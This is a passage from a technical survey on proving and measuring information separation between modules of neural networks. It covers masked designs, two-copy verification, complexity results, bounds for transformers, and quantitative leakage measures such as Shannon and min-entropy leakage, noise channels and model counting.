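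Their software is fast, and in one test it traced 73,728 inputs to as many outputs in about a quarter of a second. But its rules are unsafe for proving noninterference. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the software treats a rounded number as independent of the original, even though 0.4 rounds to 0 and 0.6 rounds to 1. A certifier who used these rules would miss anything that B sends to A through a rounding step.

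### Designs that pass

The most direct way to guarantee separation in the computation graph is to fix some weights at zero before training. *MADE* (2015) does this for a network in which each output may depend only on earlier inputs. Each hidden unit gets a number m and connects only to inputs numbered m or lower and to outputs numbered above m. Each layer has a mask with a 1 for every allowed connection and a 0 for every forbidden one.

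Multiplying the masks gives the number of paths from each input to each output. For three inputs and two hidden units, with m = 1 and m = 2, the result is:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A zero means no path exists, so the output cannot depend on that input. In a deeper network of the same kind, the certifier multiplies the masks of all the layers. The one-way pattern resembles the toy policy, where A may affect B but not the reverse. *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the MADE procedure can produce only this type of pattern, and extends the masks to other patterns.

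To certify masks, the Batch Isolation Checker would need a new rule for matrix multiplication that skips fixed zeros, because its current rule combines the labels of a whole row. The new rule wouldn't be completely safe, because in floating-point arithmetic zero times infinity is "not a number" (NaN). The toy policy lets someone replace B's activations with any finite 32-bit numbers, which can be as large as about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If one activation is 3 × 10³⁸ and a weight inside B doubles it, the result is infinity. In the next layer, the zero weight from B to A multiplies this infinity and gives NaN, which makes A's whole sum NaN.

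Leaving the forbidden connections out of the graph is safer than multiplying them by zero. The developer can do this by giving each module its own smaller matrices, and the standard rule then works without changes.

In a transformer, each module also needs its own stream entries, normalization and attention heads. Even the most separated model that Kerce and Fox built would fail this test, because its heads still share their queries and keys. That model is close to passing and already has 8% higher loss, so complete separation could well raise the loss further.

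Modules can also be kept separate until the output. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate network for each input feature and combines their results only in a final weighted sum. Each network's result has a single label, and only the sum has them all. On the data tested, these models were more accurate than logistic regression and small decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing additive models. But a sum of separate effects cannot represent an interaction, such as two medicines that are harmless alone and dangerous together. Language depends heavily on interactions, so this design would probably make a poor language model unless each module received a large part of the text.

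*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) makes a narrower claim. It adds 16 private experts to each of two layers of a language model and prevents the router from choosing them for users without permission. Training changes only the private experts' 151 million parameters. In tests, no request without permission reached a private expert. The guarantee explicitly excludes information that travels through shared attention or the residual stream, where a taint analysis would find mixed labels.

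The toy transformer can pass in full if its developer separates all these parts, because the letters' label then never reaches a digit score. One trace at the fixed length of eight characters proves the output claim for every input the policy covers, provided the program computes what the graph specifies.

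## Proving separation from the trained weights

Most trained networks fail the graph check, whether or not B affects A. The weights determine what the network computes on every input, so there is always an exact answer to whether B affects A, but finding it can take more computation than is feasible.

### Comparing a network with its copy

Noninterference compares two runs of a system, but standard verification tools check one run at a time. Self-composition solves this by combining the two runs into a single run of a larger system. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) dates the idea to 2003 and the name to 2004. For a program, the certifier makes a copy, renames every variable in it, and runs the original and the copy one after the other. The program is secure if low variables that match at the start always match at the end.

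*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) adapts the method to neural networks by placing two copies of a network side by side. The certifier gives both copies the same public input a but separate secret inputs, b and b′. Subtracting one copy's output from the other's produces a larger network with inputs a, b and b′. The original network satisfies noninterference exactly when the larger one outputs 0 for every a, b and b′.

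For g′(a, b) = a + ReLU(b) − 0.99·ReLU(b), the larger network computes

0.01·ReLU(b) − 0.01·ReLU(b′)

A verification tool can split this into cases by which ReLUs are on and which are off, since the network is linear in each case. The result is 0 when b and b′ are both negative, but it is 0.01b when b is positive and b′ is negative, so the tool reports a counterexample such as b = 3 and b′ = −1. The tool covers every case, so it always finds such a pair if one exists.

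The proof is difficult because there are so many cases. Two copies of a network with 50 ReLU units have 100 units in total, which allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Good tools rule out most of these in large groups. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that the tools available in 2017 could not verify global robustness, a similar property of pairs of inputs, but that newer ones could. This may be because trained networks seem to use only a small part of the possible combinations.

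### How hard the exact question is

Wurm (September 2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding noninterference for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other question in the class co-NP. This class contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

To show that noninterference belongs to the class, Wurm reduces it to network equivalence, the question of whether two networks always give the same output. Let N be a network with public inputs p and secret inputs s. Define two networks that both read p, s and s′:

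N₁(p, s, s′) = N(p, s)

N₂(p, s, s′) = N(p, s′)

N satisfies noninterference exactly when N₁ and N₂ are equivalent. Each is a copy of N that ignores some inputs, so an existing equivalence checker can decide whether they are equivalent once someone has written the program that sets up the check. If they are not equivalent, a short proof of this lists which ReLU units are on in each copy. This leaves a set of linear constraints, and a computer can quickly find a pair of inputs that satisfies them.

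To show that the question is as hard as any in co-NP, Wurm starts from a logical formula with m clauses, such as "x or not y or z". He builds a ReLU network M that has one input per variable and counts the satisfied clauses. M never outputs a higher value on fractional inputs than on the true-or-false values they round to. The network ReLU(M − (m − 1)) therefore reaches 1 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and otherwise always outputs 0.

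If every input is secret, noninterference means that the output is constant, which is true exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast method for deciding noninterference for every ReLU network would therefore also decide whether any given formula of this kind has a solution, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method for that problem exists. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs a network of only about 1,200 units.

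The theorem rules out a method that is always correct, always gives an answer and is always fast, unless P = NP. It does not rule out methods that are slow on some networks or sometimes answer "unknown". It also implies little about any particular trained network, which may be much easier to check than one built from a difficult formula. It doesn't apply to networks designed so that the answer is obvious.

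### When the range of inputs decides

Wurm's definition allows the inputs to be any real numbers. Real inputs usually have limits, and those limits can change the answer. Take

f(a, b) = a + ReLU(0.01b − 1)

If b stays between 0 and 50, 0.01b − 1 is at most −0.5, so the ReLU is off and the output is always a. The weight of 0.01 leaks no information about b in this range, although a graph check would still put B's label on the output. The unit turns on only when b exceeds 100, and at b = 200 it outputs 1. The same weights therefore satisfy noninterference for 0 ≤ b ≤ 50 but violate it for unrestricted inputs.

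A certifier can add such limits to the two-copy question without moving it to a harder complexity class, because Wurm's general lemma covers any linear constraints on the inputs. Justifying the limits is harder. If b is a pixel or a field in a form, the program can reject values above 50. If b is an activation inside module B, a maximum of 50 over a million test texts doesn't prove that b will stay within that limit on the next text. The certifier has to derive the limit from the weights, or the developer has to make the program cap b at 50. The toy policy would reject this network, since it sets no such limit on B's activations.

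If a trained network fails the graph check but still satisfies exact noninterference, the main reason is probably that some units stay off over the whole range. The other possible reason is perfect cancellation, which requires trained numbers to match to the last digit.

### Exact separation or a tolerance

Wurm himself thinks that exact noninterference is the wrong specification for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail the specification, typically by a margin too small to matter. People usually just want the output not to depend much on the secret.

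His alternative compares two sets of inputs, A₁ and A₂, such as records with and without a protected attribute. For every input x in A₁ there must be some x′ in A₂ with

distance between N(x) and N(x′) ≤ δ

and the same must hold with the sets exchanged. The words "for every" followed by "there is" put this problem in Π₂ᵖ, a class one level above co-NP. Wurm conjectures that it is complete for that class, but has not proved it, so the problem may turn out to be easier.

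This alternative doesn't suit modules very well, because it compares sets of outputs rather than runs with the same public input. For example, let N(a, b) = |a − b|, where a ranges from 0 to 1. The output is a if b = 0, and 1 − a if b = 1. Both sets of outputs are the interval from 0 to 1, so the network passes even with δ = 0. But when a = 0.1, changing b from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0.1 to 0.9, and module A may well have access to a.

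A tolerance on matched pairs avoids this problem:

|f(a, b) − f(a, b′)| ≤ δ for all a, b and b′

This version stays in co-NP by Wurm's lemma, since it uses only universal quantifiers and all its conditions are linear. For δ below 1 it is also no easier than the exact version, because the output of the network built from a formula can change from 0 to 1. Wurm lists as an open problem whether any specification between his two is both meaningful for trained models and decidable at the lower level. The matched-pair tolerance looks like a good candidate.

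A small δ limits how far A's output can move, but not what that output reveals. For example, the function a + 0.01b satisfies the condition with δ = 0.03 when b lies between 0 and 3, yet anyone who knows a and reads the exact output can calculate b. The limit may still be enough for a researcher who wants to interpret A alone.

This is one reason to design for exact separation instead of measuring how close a trained network comes to it. Hardware security offers a good precedent. In *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures*, Tan, Biernacki and colleagues (2023) verified a small processor unit, the only part of the machine that handles decrypted data. The unit does arithmetic and comparisons but has no instructions for memory access or branching, and every result leaves it encrypted. They proved that no program can use it to leak data directly or through digital side channels such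 as timing, though the proof does not cover physical ones such as power use. Their checks also caught the leaks in all four faulty designs they tested.

The proof was feasible because the unit is small. Tan and colleagues contrast it with Intel's SGX, which protects data inside an ordinary processor. A proof for SGX would have to model every processor feature that exposes registers, and any change to the architecture would invalidate the proof. Wurm makes a similar point about monotonicity, the requirement that an output never falls when a given input rises. If a design guarantees monotonicity, a simple inspection of its structure can replace a co-NP-complete check. Modules with no forbidden connections can also be checked by inspection, so exact noninterference is a reasonable specification for them, even if it is hopeless for an ordinary trained network.

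### Bounding how far A can move

For a network that already has connections between its modules, the practical option is to prove an upper bound on B's influence. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) does this with the two-copy question. A solver searches for two inputs that differ only in the forbidden feature and whose outputs differ by more than κ. If it proves that no such pair exists, κ is an upper bound. Repeating the search with different values of κ narrows down the largest possible change, which the paper calls the certified influence.

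They used it to check whether editing a network had removed a skill. In one small network, the edit reduced the influence from 22 to less than 0.001. In another, whose skills were deliberately entangled, they proved that the skill was gone, but the forbidden input could still move the output by up to 10, down from 63. On a very small transformer with simple gates in place of softmax, the influence was exactly 0. They also built an edit that passed tests at 40,401 points although the skill survived in a narrow gap between them. The solver found a pair of inputs that exposed the surviving skill.

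Exact answers soon take too much computation. Bound propagation is faster because it carries a range for each number through the network, layer by layer, and widens the range wherever the exact shape is too complicated. The resulting bound is sound, meaning it is never too low, but it may be far too high.

Tracking the difference between two copies of a network can give a much tighter bound than subtracting their separate output ranges. Take two copies of ReLU(a + 0.01b) that share the same a but may have different b, with a between −1 and 1 and b between 0 and 3. Each copy's output lies between 0 and 1.03, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 1.03. But because a is shared, the sums inside the ReLUs differ by at most 0.03, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. Tracking the difference therefore gives a bound of 0.03, which is the true maximum. *Differential Zonotopes for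 Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, with two identical networks and identical inputs. Subtracting separate ranges allows a difference of up to 1, while tracking the difference proves that it is 0.

A Lipschitz constant is a cruder bound, a number L such that changing the input by e changes the output by at most L·e. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out the practical advantage that its certifier calculates such constants once and can then use them for any input and any size of change. For a deep network, the usual method is to multiply the layers' constants. If each of 24 layers can at most double a change, the product is about 17 million, but the real network may never amplify a change nearly that much, because the input that one layer stretches most is rarely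 the one that the next layer stretches most.

### Network sizes reached

For plain ReLU networks, tools that verify properties of paired inputs have improved quickly. Athavale and colleagues compare their tool with an earlier one that had only handled networks of up to 15 ReLU units. Theirs verified a network with 500 units and 561 inputs over its entire input range, proving that two inputs differing by at most 0.001 in each entry get the same class whenever the network is confident about one of them. This took less than three seconds, while a deeper network with 300 units took between three minutes and almost two hours, depending on the confidence required. The larger network may have been easier because its developers had trained it with a penalty on the size of its weights, which tends to help verification. When the permitted difference rose to 0.01, the tool could verify the larger network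 only at 99% confidence, and ran out of time or memory at lower confidence levels.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly bounds how far an output can move, which is closer to what a certificate of separation needs. If the bound is too loose, the tool splits the problem in two by whether a unit has a larger value in the first copy of the network or the second. Earlier tools split on whether a unit was on or off. Splitting on the difference settled more cases on four of five benchmarks, but fewer on CIFAR-10. The networks had 305 to 9,518 units. Together with the simpler method it runs first, the tool settled 319 of 817 cases within the time limits.

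These cases cover small regions. In the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both inputs had to be within 12/256 of one particular picture at every pixel, and often much closer. A separation certificate has to hold when B's part of the input varies over its whole permitted range and everything else stays fixed. Neither group tested that, and the results with larger differences suggest it would be much harder.

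### Bounds for transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than plain networks, and researchers disagree about why. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) puts more emphasis on the products of queries and keys. The strongest evidence, from Ataei's *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), supports the second view. Ataei proved that finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query can vary. If the query is fixed, a computer can find the exact worst case efficiently, even with the softmax.

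This suggests designing the modules so that B cannot change the query of a head in A. A certifier can then calculate B's exact worst effect on that head, even if B can change the keys and values the head reads.

Ataei also measured how loose the available bounds are on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. He let every token in a head's input change by a small percentage of its size, and compared each bound with the largest change in the head's output that an extensive search could find. The table gives the median excess as a multiple of the output's actual range of movement, so 1 means the bound is too high by that entire range. CROWN is a widely used bound-propagation method that encloses each operation between two linear functions.

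| Change in each token | Simple ranges | CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.0093 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 0.098 |

Simple ranges are useless even for tiny changes. Ataei's method gives much tighter bounds than CROWN but takes about 22 seconds per case, compared with 0.02 seconds or less. It also covers only one attention head and varies the tokens after normalization, so a certifier would have to bound B's effect on the shared normalization factor separately. Ataei tested CROWN on the nonlinear part of the effect for a whole GPT-2 block, and its bounds were typically more than 100 times too high.

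Uddin and colleagues used CROWN on a complete softmax transformer with two layers and a width of 64. They proved that a removed skill stays removed as long as the input vectors move by no more than 0.0091. The smallest change with which an attack restored the skill was 0.03, so the actual limit lies between those two values. Replacing one token with another moves the input by at least 2.94, more than 300 times the certified distance, so the proof doesn't cover even a single-token change.

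Training can keep the Lipschitz constant low, but so far only by making the model much less accurate. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time. Matching the ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. None of these methods comes close to a useful bound on one module's influence in a full-size language model.

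### Why a certificate lapses when the weights change

A proof from the weights holds only for those exact weights. Even then, the proven claim can fail when the network runs, because solvers usually assume exact arithmetic and the running program rounds. Uddin and colleagues constructed a claim that was true with no margin. Their solver proved it, but the running program violated it by about 10⁻¹⁶. They therefore repeated their main exact proofs with a margin far larger than the rounding error. Exact noninterference leaves no room for such a margin, except where a unit is safely off.

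Compressing a model rounds its weights much more coarsely. Suppose B reaches A along two paths that cancel, one with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with weights −0.24 and 1. After rounding to one decimal place, the paths carry 0.24 and −0.2 times B's signal, so 4% of it reaches A. Fine-tuning can also let signal through by turning on a unit that was off. In the example with ReLU(0.01b − 1), raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.03 makes the unit output 0.5 at b = 50, which is inside the certified range.

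Sometimes the certifier can update a bound without starting again. Suppose B could move the old network's output by at most δ, and the new network's output differs from the old one's by at most η on every input in the range. Then B can move the new output by at most

δ + 2η

because each of the two runs may have shifted by η. With δ = 0.03 and η = 0.005, the new bound is 0.04. Tools such as VeryDiff, on which Athavale and colleagues built theirs, are designed to compare a network with a modified version of itself, so they can supply η for small ReLU networks. Exact noninterference doesn't survive this step, since δ = 0 turns into 2η.

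Certifying every set of weights within some tolerance in advance would be more convenient, but Wurm shows why this is a different kind of problem. With fixed weights, a unit multiplies unknown inputs by known numbers, so the constraints are linear in each case. If the weights are also unknown, the unit multiplies two unknowns, and each further layer multiplies the result by more unknown weights.

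He proved that deciding whether some permitted weights and input lead to a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This is true even for networks without ReLU, where the same question about fixed weights is easy. A smaller tolerance doesn't make the problem easier, even if the tolerance shrinks as the network grows. His proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in convolutional networks and in transformers, which use the same weights at every position. If every weight appears only once, or only one weight is uncertain, the difficulty is unknown. The theorem covers single runs, but there is little reason to expect pairs of runs to be easier. Certifiers can still calculate sound bounds by giving each weight a range, though those bounds will be looser than for fixed weights.

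Separation by design avoids most of this. Rounding and fine-tuning can change existing weights, but they can't send a signal along a connection the graph doesn't have. Under the toy policy, the certificate still lapses after fine-tuning, because it also covers what the training data taught each module. A developer who compresses the model has to repeat the graph check if the new version adds a shared operation, such as a single 8-bit scale for both modules.

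## Measuring how much leaks and setting a limit

Most trained networks fail exact noninterference, so a certifier will often want to know how much B reveals to A. A bound on how far B can move A's output doesn't measure this, because even a tiny shift can reveal b exactly to an observer who reads enough digits of the output. Computer security has leakage measures that give the amount in bits.

### Three measures of leakage

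*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) starts from the equation that an observer's initial uncertainty about a secret equals the information leaked plus the uncertainty that remains. Measures of leakage differ in how they define uncertainty.

The older one uses Shannon entropy, the average number of bits that the best code needs to transmit the secret. For a secret S that takes the value s with probability p(s),

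H(S) = sum over all s of p(s) · log₂(1/p(s))

If H(S | Y) is the average entropy that remains after the observer sees the output Y, then

Shannon leakage = H(S) − H(S | Y)

This quantity is also called mutual information. Smith's own measure uses the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Let V(S) be that chance before the observer sees the output, and V(S | Y) the average chance afterwards. Then

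min-entropy leakage = log₂( V(S | Y) / V(S) )

Channel capacity is the largest Shannon leakage that any distribution of the secret can produce.

Suppose a source has four equally likely values and the observer sees one of two outputs, each of which comes from two of the values. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, so the Shannon leakage is 1 bit. The chance of a correct guess rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 2, also 1 bit. If one value leads to the first output and three lead to the other, the Shannon leakage is 0.81 bits. The min-entropy leakage is still 1 bit, because the observer guesses correctly half the time. The capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

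Smith proved that if a program is deterministic and its secrets are equally likely, the min-entropy leakage equals the capacity, and both equal the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. This helps a certifier, who can count outputs without knowing how often B will take each value in use.

Smith's programs have only a secret input. For a function f(a, b), the certifier has to fix a, calculate the leakage about b, and repeat this for other values of a. The certifier should state whether the certificate reports the average leakage over a or the largest leakage.

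### Why similar Shannon leakage can mean different risks

Smith's main argument compares two programs with a large, uniformly distributed secret. With a 64-bit secret, one program outputs the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The other always outputs the secret's last nine bits.

| | Whole secret if a multiple of 8 | Last nine bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
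| Remaining Shannon entropy | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret in one try | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

Measured by Shannon leakage, the program that reveals everything one time in eight is slightly safer than the other. A module that leaks little on most inputs but reveals everything on a few would look just as harmless.

Min-entropy leakage also misses some differences in security. A program that always outputs all but the last three bits of the secret leaks 61 bits, the same as the multiple-of-8 program. Smith points out that the first program is less secure if the attacker may guess several times, but may be more secure if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, because the multiple-of-8 program lets the attacker know when a guess is safe.

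*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) therefore lets the analyst specify what the attacker wants. A gain function gives the benefit to the attacker of each guess for each possible secret. It can reward a guess that is close to the secret, or one that gets only part of the secret or some property of it right. For example, an observer of module B may care only about whether the text B is processing is about viruses, not about its exact wording.

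A certifier can't list every attacker's aims, but one bound covers them all if gains are never negative. Suppose the observer sees one of n possible outputs. Someone who sees nothing could pick one of the n at random and act as if it had appeared. This guess is right with probability 1/n, so the guesser expects at least 1/n of the gain of someone who sees the output. Seeing the output therefore multiplies the expected gain by at most n, which means it leaks at most log₂ n bits. *An Axiomatic Approach to Quantitative Information Flow*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, also reports a way to compare two systems without choosing a gain function. One system leaks no more than another, for every gain function and every distribution of the secret, exactly when its output could be produced by processing the other's output. Rounding an output therefore never increases what it leaks.

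All these figures are averages over outputs, or bounds on those averages, and a single output can reveal much more. *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) measures the leakage of one observed output. For a password checker with 1,024 equally likely passwords, a rejection reveals 0.0014 bits because it rules out one password, while an acceptance reveals all 10 bits.

### Real numbers and rounding

These definitions break down for a network that computes with exact real numbers. If the output is 1 + 0.001b and b can be any real number, the output determines every digit of b, an unlimited amount of information. If b takes one of a million equally likely values, the leakage is about 20 bits, even if the weight shrinks from 0.001 to a billionth. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that several research groups found this problem when they tried to measure the information in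 a network's layers. For deterministic networks with continuous inputs, the mutual information between the input and a layer is either infinite or a constant.

Real computers round, so the answer depends on the number format. The table gives the capacity for the output 1 + 0.001b. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has the range of the 32-bit format float32 but far fewer digits.

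| Format of the output | Gap between numbers just above 1 | b is 0 or 1 | b is anywhere from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | none | 1 bit | unlimited |
| float32 | 0.00000012 | 1 bit | about 13 bits |
| float16 | 0.00098 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| bfloat16 | 0.0078 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In bfloat16, 1.001 rounds to 1, so the observer sees the same output whether b is 0 or 1. In float32 the two outputs differ, and b leaks completely.

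Bfloat16 does not block all signals of size 0.001. Near 0.1 its numbers are only 0.0005 apart, so 0.1 and 0.101 remain different. Even above 1, a signal can get through, depending on the other input, because many programs add in float32 and round only the result they store. For example, such a program might compute a + 0.001b, where b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If a is 1.0035, the two possible sums are 1.0035 and 1.0045, which round to 1 and 1.0078. The rounded sums differ for about 13% of the values of a between 1 and 2, so an observer who knows a learns 0.13 bits about b on average. The policy also has to say where the rounding takes place, because a faster program might pass the unrounded sum straight to the next operation.

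Number formats provide a simple upper bound on how much a narrow channel can leak. A shared RMSNorm step sends A one scaling factor that depends on B. If this factor can lie between 1 and 1.1, roughly the size of change that Ahmad and colleagues saw in Gemma, float32 can represent about 840,000 values for it, so each step can leak up to about 20 bits at each position in the text. If the program rounds the factor to bfloat16 before using it, there are only 14 possible values, or less than 4 bits. This lower limit doesn't hold if the program multiplies A's entries by the exact factor and then rounds each result, because the entries cross rounding boundaries at different values of the factor and together can reveal it much more precisely.

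### Noise, and how small leaks add up

Noise in a network also limits leakage. Some researchers, however, added noise or grouped activations into bins solely to calculate the mutual information. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes the two cases and explains that mutual information becomes meaningful when the noise is part of the running network. Otherwise the figure depends on the size of the bins, and a real observer can read the activations without any noise.

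Adding real noise to a network need not reduce its accuracy much. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes networks that add independent Gaussian noise to every unit in each hidden layer. In four-layer image classifiers trained on MNIST, noise with a standard deviation below 0.1 had little effect on accuracy, though those networks are very small by current standards. The noise must be unpredictable, because an observer who knows the random seed can subtract it.

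For a channel with Gaussian noise and a limit on the average power of the signal, the capacity per use is

C = ½ · log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, the capacity is ½ · log₂ 1.01, or about 0.007 bits. Since power is the square of size, the signal is a tenth of the size of the noise, and nobody would notice it in a single activation. But if B can reach 1,000 coordinates of A's activations, each with independent noise, the capacities add up to about 7 bits per token. Over 1,000 tokens, that is about 900 bytes, enough for a paragraph of text.

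B could use this channel with a simple code, adding the same small positive or negative signal to all 1,000 coordinates while a unit in A takes their average. Averaging makes the noise about 32 times smaller, so the signal becomes about three times as large as the noise. The unit then reads B's bit correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

Noise that the coordinates share gives much less protection. If two coordinates get the same noise and B shifts them in opposite directions, subtracting one from the other removes the noise and leaves B's effect.

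Adding noise also turns a proven bound on B's influence into a bound on leakage. In the earlier example, the output is a + 0.01b and b is between 0 and 3, so B can move the output by at most 0.03 and its signal has a standard deviation of at most 0.015. If the network adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the signal-to-noise power ratio is at most 0.01, and an observer who knows a learns at most about 0.007 bits each time b changes.

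Smith's warning about Shannon leakage still applies. Suppose each of the 1,000 coordinates carries a different secret bit, as a positive or negative signal a tenth of the size of the noise. The observer guesses each bit correctly 54% of the time instead of 50%. The chance of guessing all 1,000 rises by a factor of about 2¹¹¹, so the min-entropy leakage is 111 bits, even though the Shannon capacity is only 7. The chance is still negligible in this case, rising from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁸⁸⁹, but the example shows that a capacity of 7 bits doesn't limit the increase to a factor of 2⁷.

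### Counting outputs

The most reliable way to get an upper bound on leakage is to count the outputs that the observer could see. For ordinary programs, tools do this by model counting, which means translating the program into a logical formula and counting the solutions. In *Model Counting Modulo Theories*, Phan (2015) describes earlier methods as either fast but possibly very loose, or precise but slow. In one precise method, checking that a program has at most N outputs requires joining N + 1 copies of it. Noninterference needs only two copies, but a limit of 10 bits (1,024 outputs) would need 1,025. Phan's method cut the analysis time for some Linux kernel programs from hours to seconds.

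Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, applied model counting to binarized networks, in which every weight is 1 or −1 and every unit has only two possible outputs. They proved that exact counting is #P-hard even for these networks, so they used approximate counting. Their tool divides the solutions at random into many small groups, counts one group exactly and multiplies by the number of groups. For example, 50 solutions in one of 1,024 groups give an estimate of 51,200. The user sets a tolerance ε and a confidence level, and the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with at least that confidence. This is accurate enough for measuring leakage, because a factor-of-two error in the number of outputs changes the measured leakage by only one bit.

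The tool answered 97.1% of 1,056 questions about 84 networks, which had 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, within 24 hours each. Some of these questions come close to measuring leakage by counting the inputs for which the prediction stays the same when only a sensitive feature, such as gender, changes. If the feature has two equally likely values, an observer who sees the prediction and knows the rest of the input learns 1 bit if changing the feature would change the prediction, and nothing otherwise. A prediction that changes for 3% of inputs therefore leaks 0.03 bits on average. The count weights every possible input equally, though, including many that would never occur in use.

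A counting tool can also contain mistakes. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built one that produces a proof with each answer, and a separate, verified program checks the proof. The tool gave fully certified answers to 86% of the counting questions in a set of robustness tests, compared with 4% for the best earlier method. During development, the proof checking exposed a bug in their own solver.

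Neither group counted what one module can send to another, but the same method could do it. The certifier would fix A's input, let B's vary, and count the different values that A receives. Scaling this up would be difficult because these networks are tiny next to a language model and their units have only two values. Ordinary number formats make even yes-or-no questions harder. Wurm cites a proof that verifying networks in fixed-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for claims about individual bits. With exact arithmetic, the question is co-NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. For a large model, a practical approach is to make the channel so narrow that anyone can count its values by hand, as with the rounded normalization factor.

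### Estimating leakage from samples

When nobody can analyze a system directly, the only way left to estimate its leakage is to run it many times. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) does this with machine learning. It runs the system on randomly chosen secrets, records the outputs, and trains a classifier to predict the secret from the output. With enough examples, the error rate of certain classifiers approaches the lowest error any observer could achieve, and the min-entropy leakage follows from that lowest error.

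The number of examples this takes depends heavily on the system. The table shows the number for two methods. One counts how often each output occurs with each secret, and the other assumes that an unfamiliar output comes from the same secret as the most similar output seen before.

| System | Counting frequencies | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, similar outputs usually share a secret | 35,016 | 333 |
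| 100 secrets, 100 outputs, no pattern | 10,070 | 10,070 |
| 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs, designed to mislead | 22,908 | 29,863 |

No method of estimating leakage is best for every system, and none has guaranteed accuracy with a limited number of examples. Cherubin and colleagues also cite a proof by Boreale and Paolini that, without substantial prior knowledge about the outputs, no estimator does better than trying every input.

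Estimates of Shannon leakage have a different limit. McAllester proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) that, without assumptions about the distribution, the lower bound a method can establish with high confidence from N samples grows only with the logarithm of N. In the version given by *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), a million samples can establish at most about 20 bits, and establishing 40 bits would take about a trillion.

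A certificate needs an upper bound on leakage, which is harder still to establish. If B encrypts a random 64-bit number with a fixed secret key and sends the result to A, all 64 bits leak, since each number gives a different result. But a million samples of the number and its encrypted result would look just like a million pairs of unrelated random numbers. No estimator could distinguish the two cases using only the samples, so the samples can't justify an upper bound below 64 bits. For the same reason, a classifier's failure to predict a secret doesn't show that little has leaked.

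Sampling works better if the tester can change the source while keeping everything else fixed. Suppose the source has two equally likely values, and the tester compares A's output for both values on a million random inputs. If the output never changes, the tester can be 95% confident that it changes for fewer than 3 in a million inputs of this kind, and so that the average leakage is below 0.000003 bits. The full bit could still leak on some rare input.

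### What a limited observer can use

The leak in the encryption example may not matter. All the information reaches A, but A can't use it without breaking the encryption. Smith recognized this limitation of his measures and thought it would be valuable, though difficult, to combine them with the limits on computation that cryptographers use.

Usable information is one way to do so. The certifier first chooses a class of observers, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. Let L₀ be the lowest average prediction loss, in bits, that any of them can achieve without seeing the output, and L₁ the lowest they can achieve after seeing it. Then

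usable information = L₀ − L₁

If the class contains every possible observer, this equals the Shannon leakage.

A class that is too weak can make a serious leak look like none at all. Suppose B sends A two random bits, y₁ and y₂, and the secret is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Neither bit alone says anything about the secret. An observer limited to logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the two bits into a probability, can do no better on average than to give both answers a probability of one half every time. Its loss stays at 1 bit, so for such observers the usable information is 0. But A can recover the secret exactly with two units:

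secret = ReLU(y₁ + y₂) − 2·ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1)

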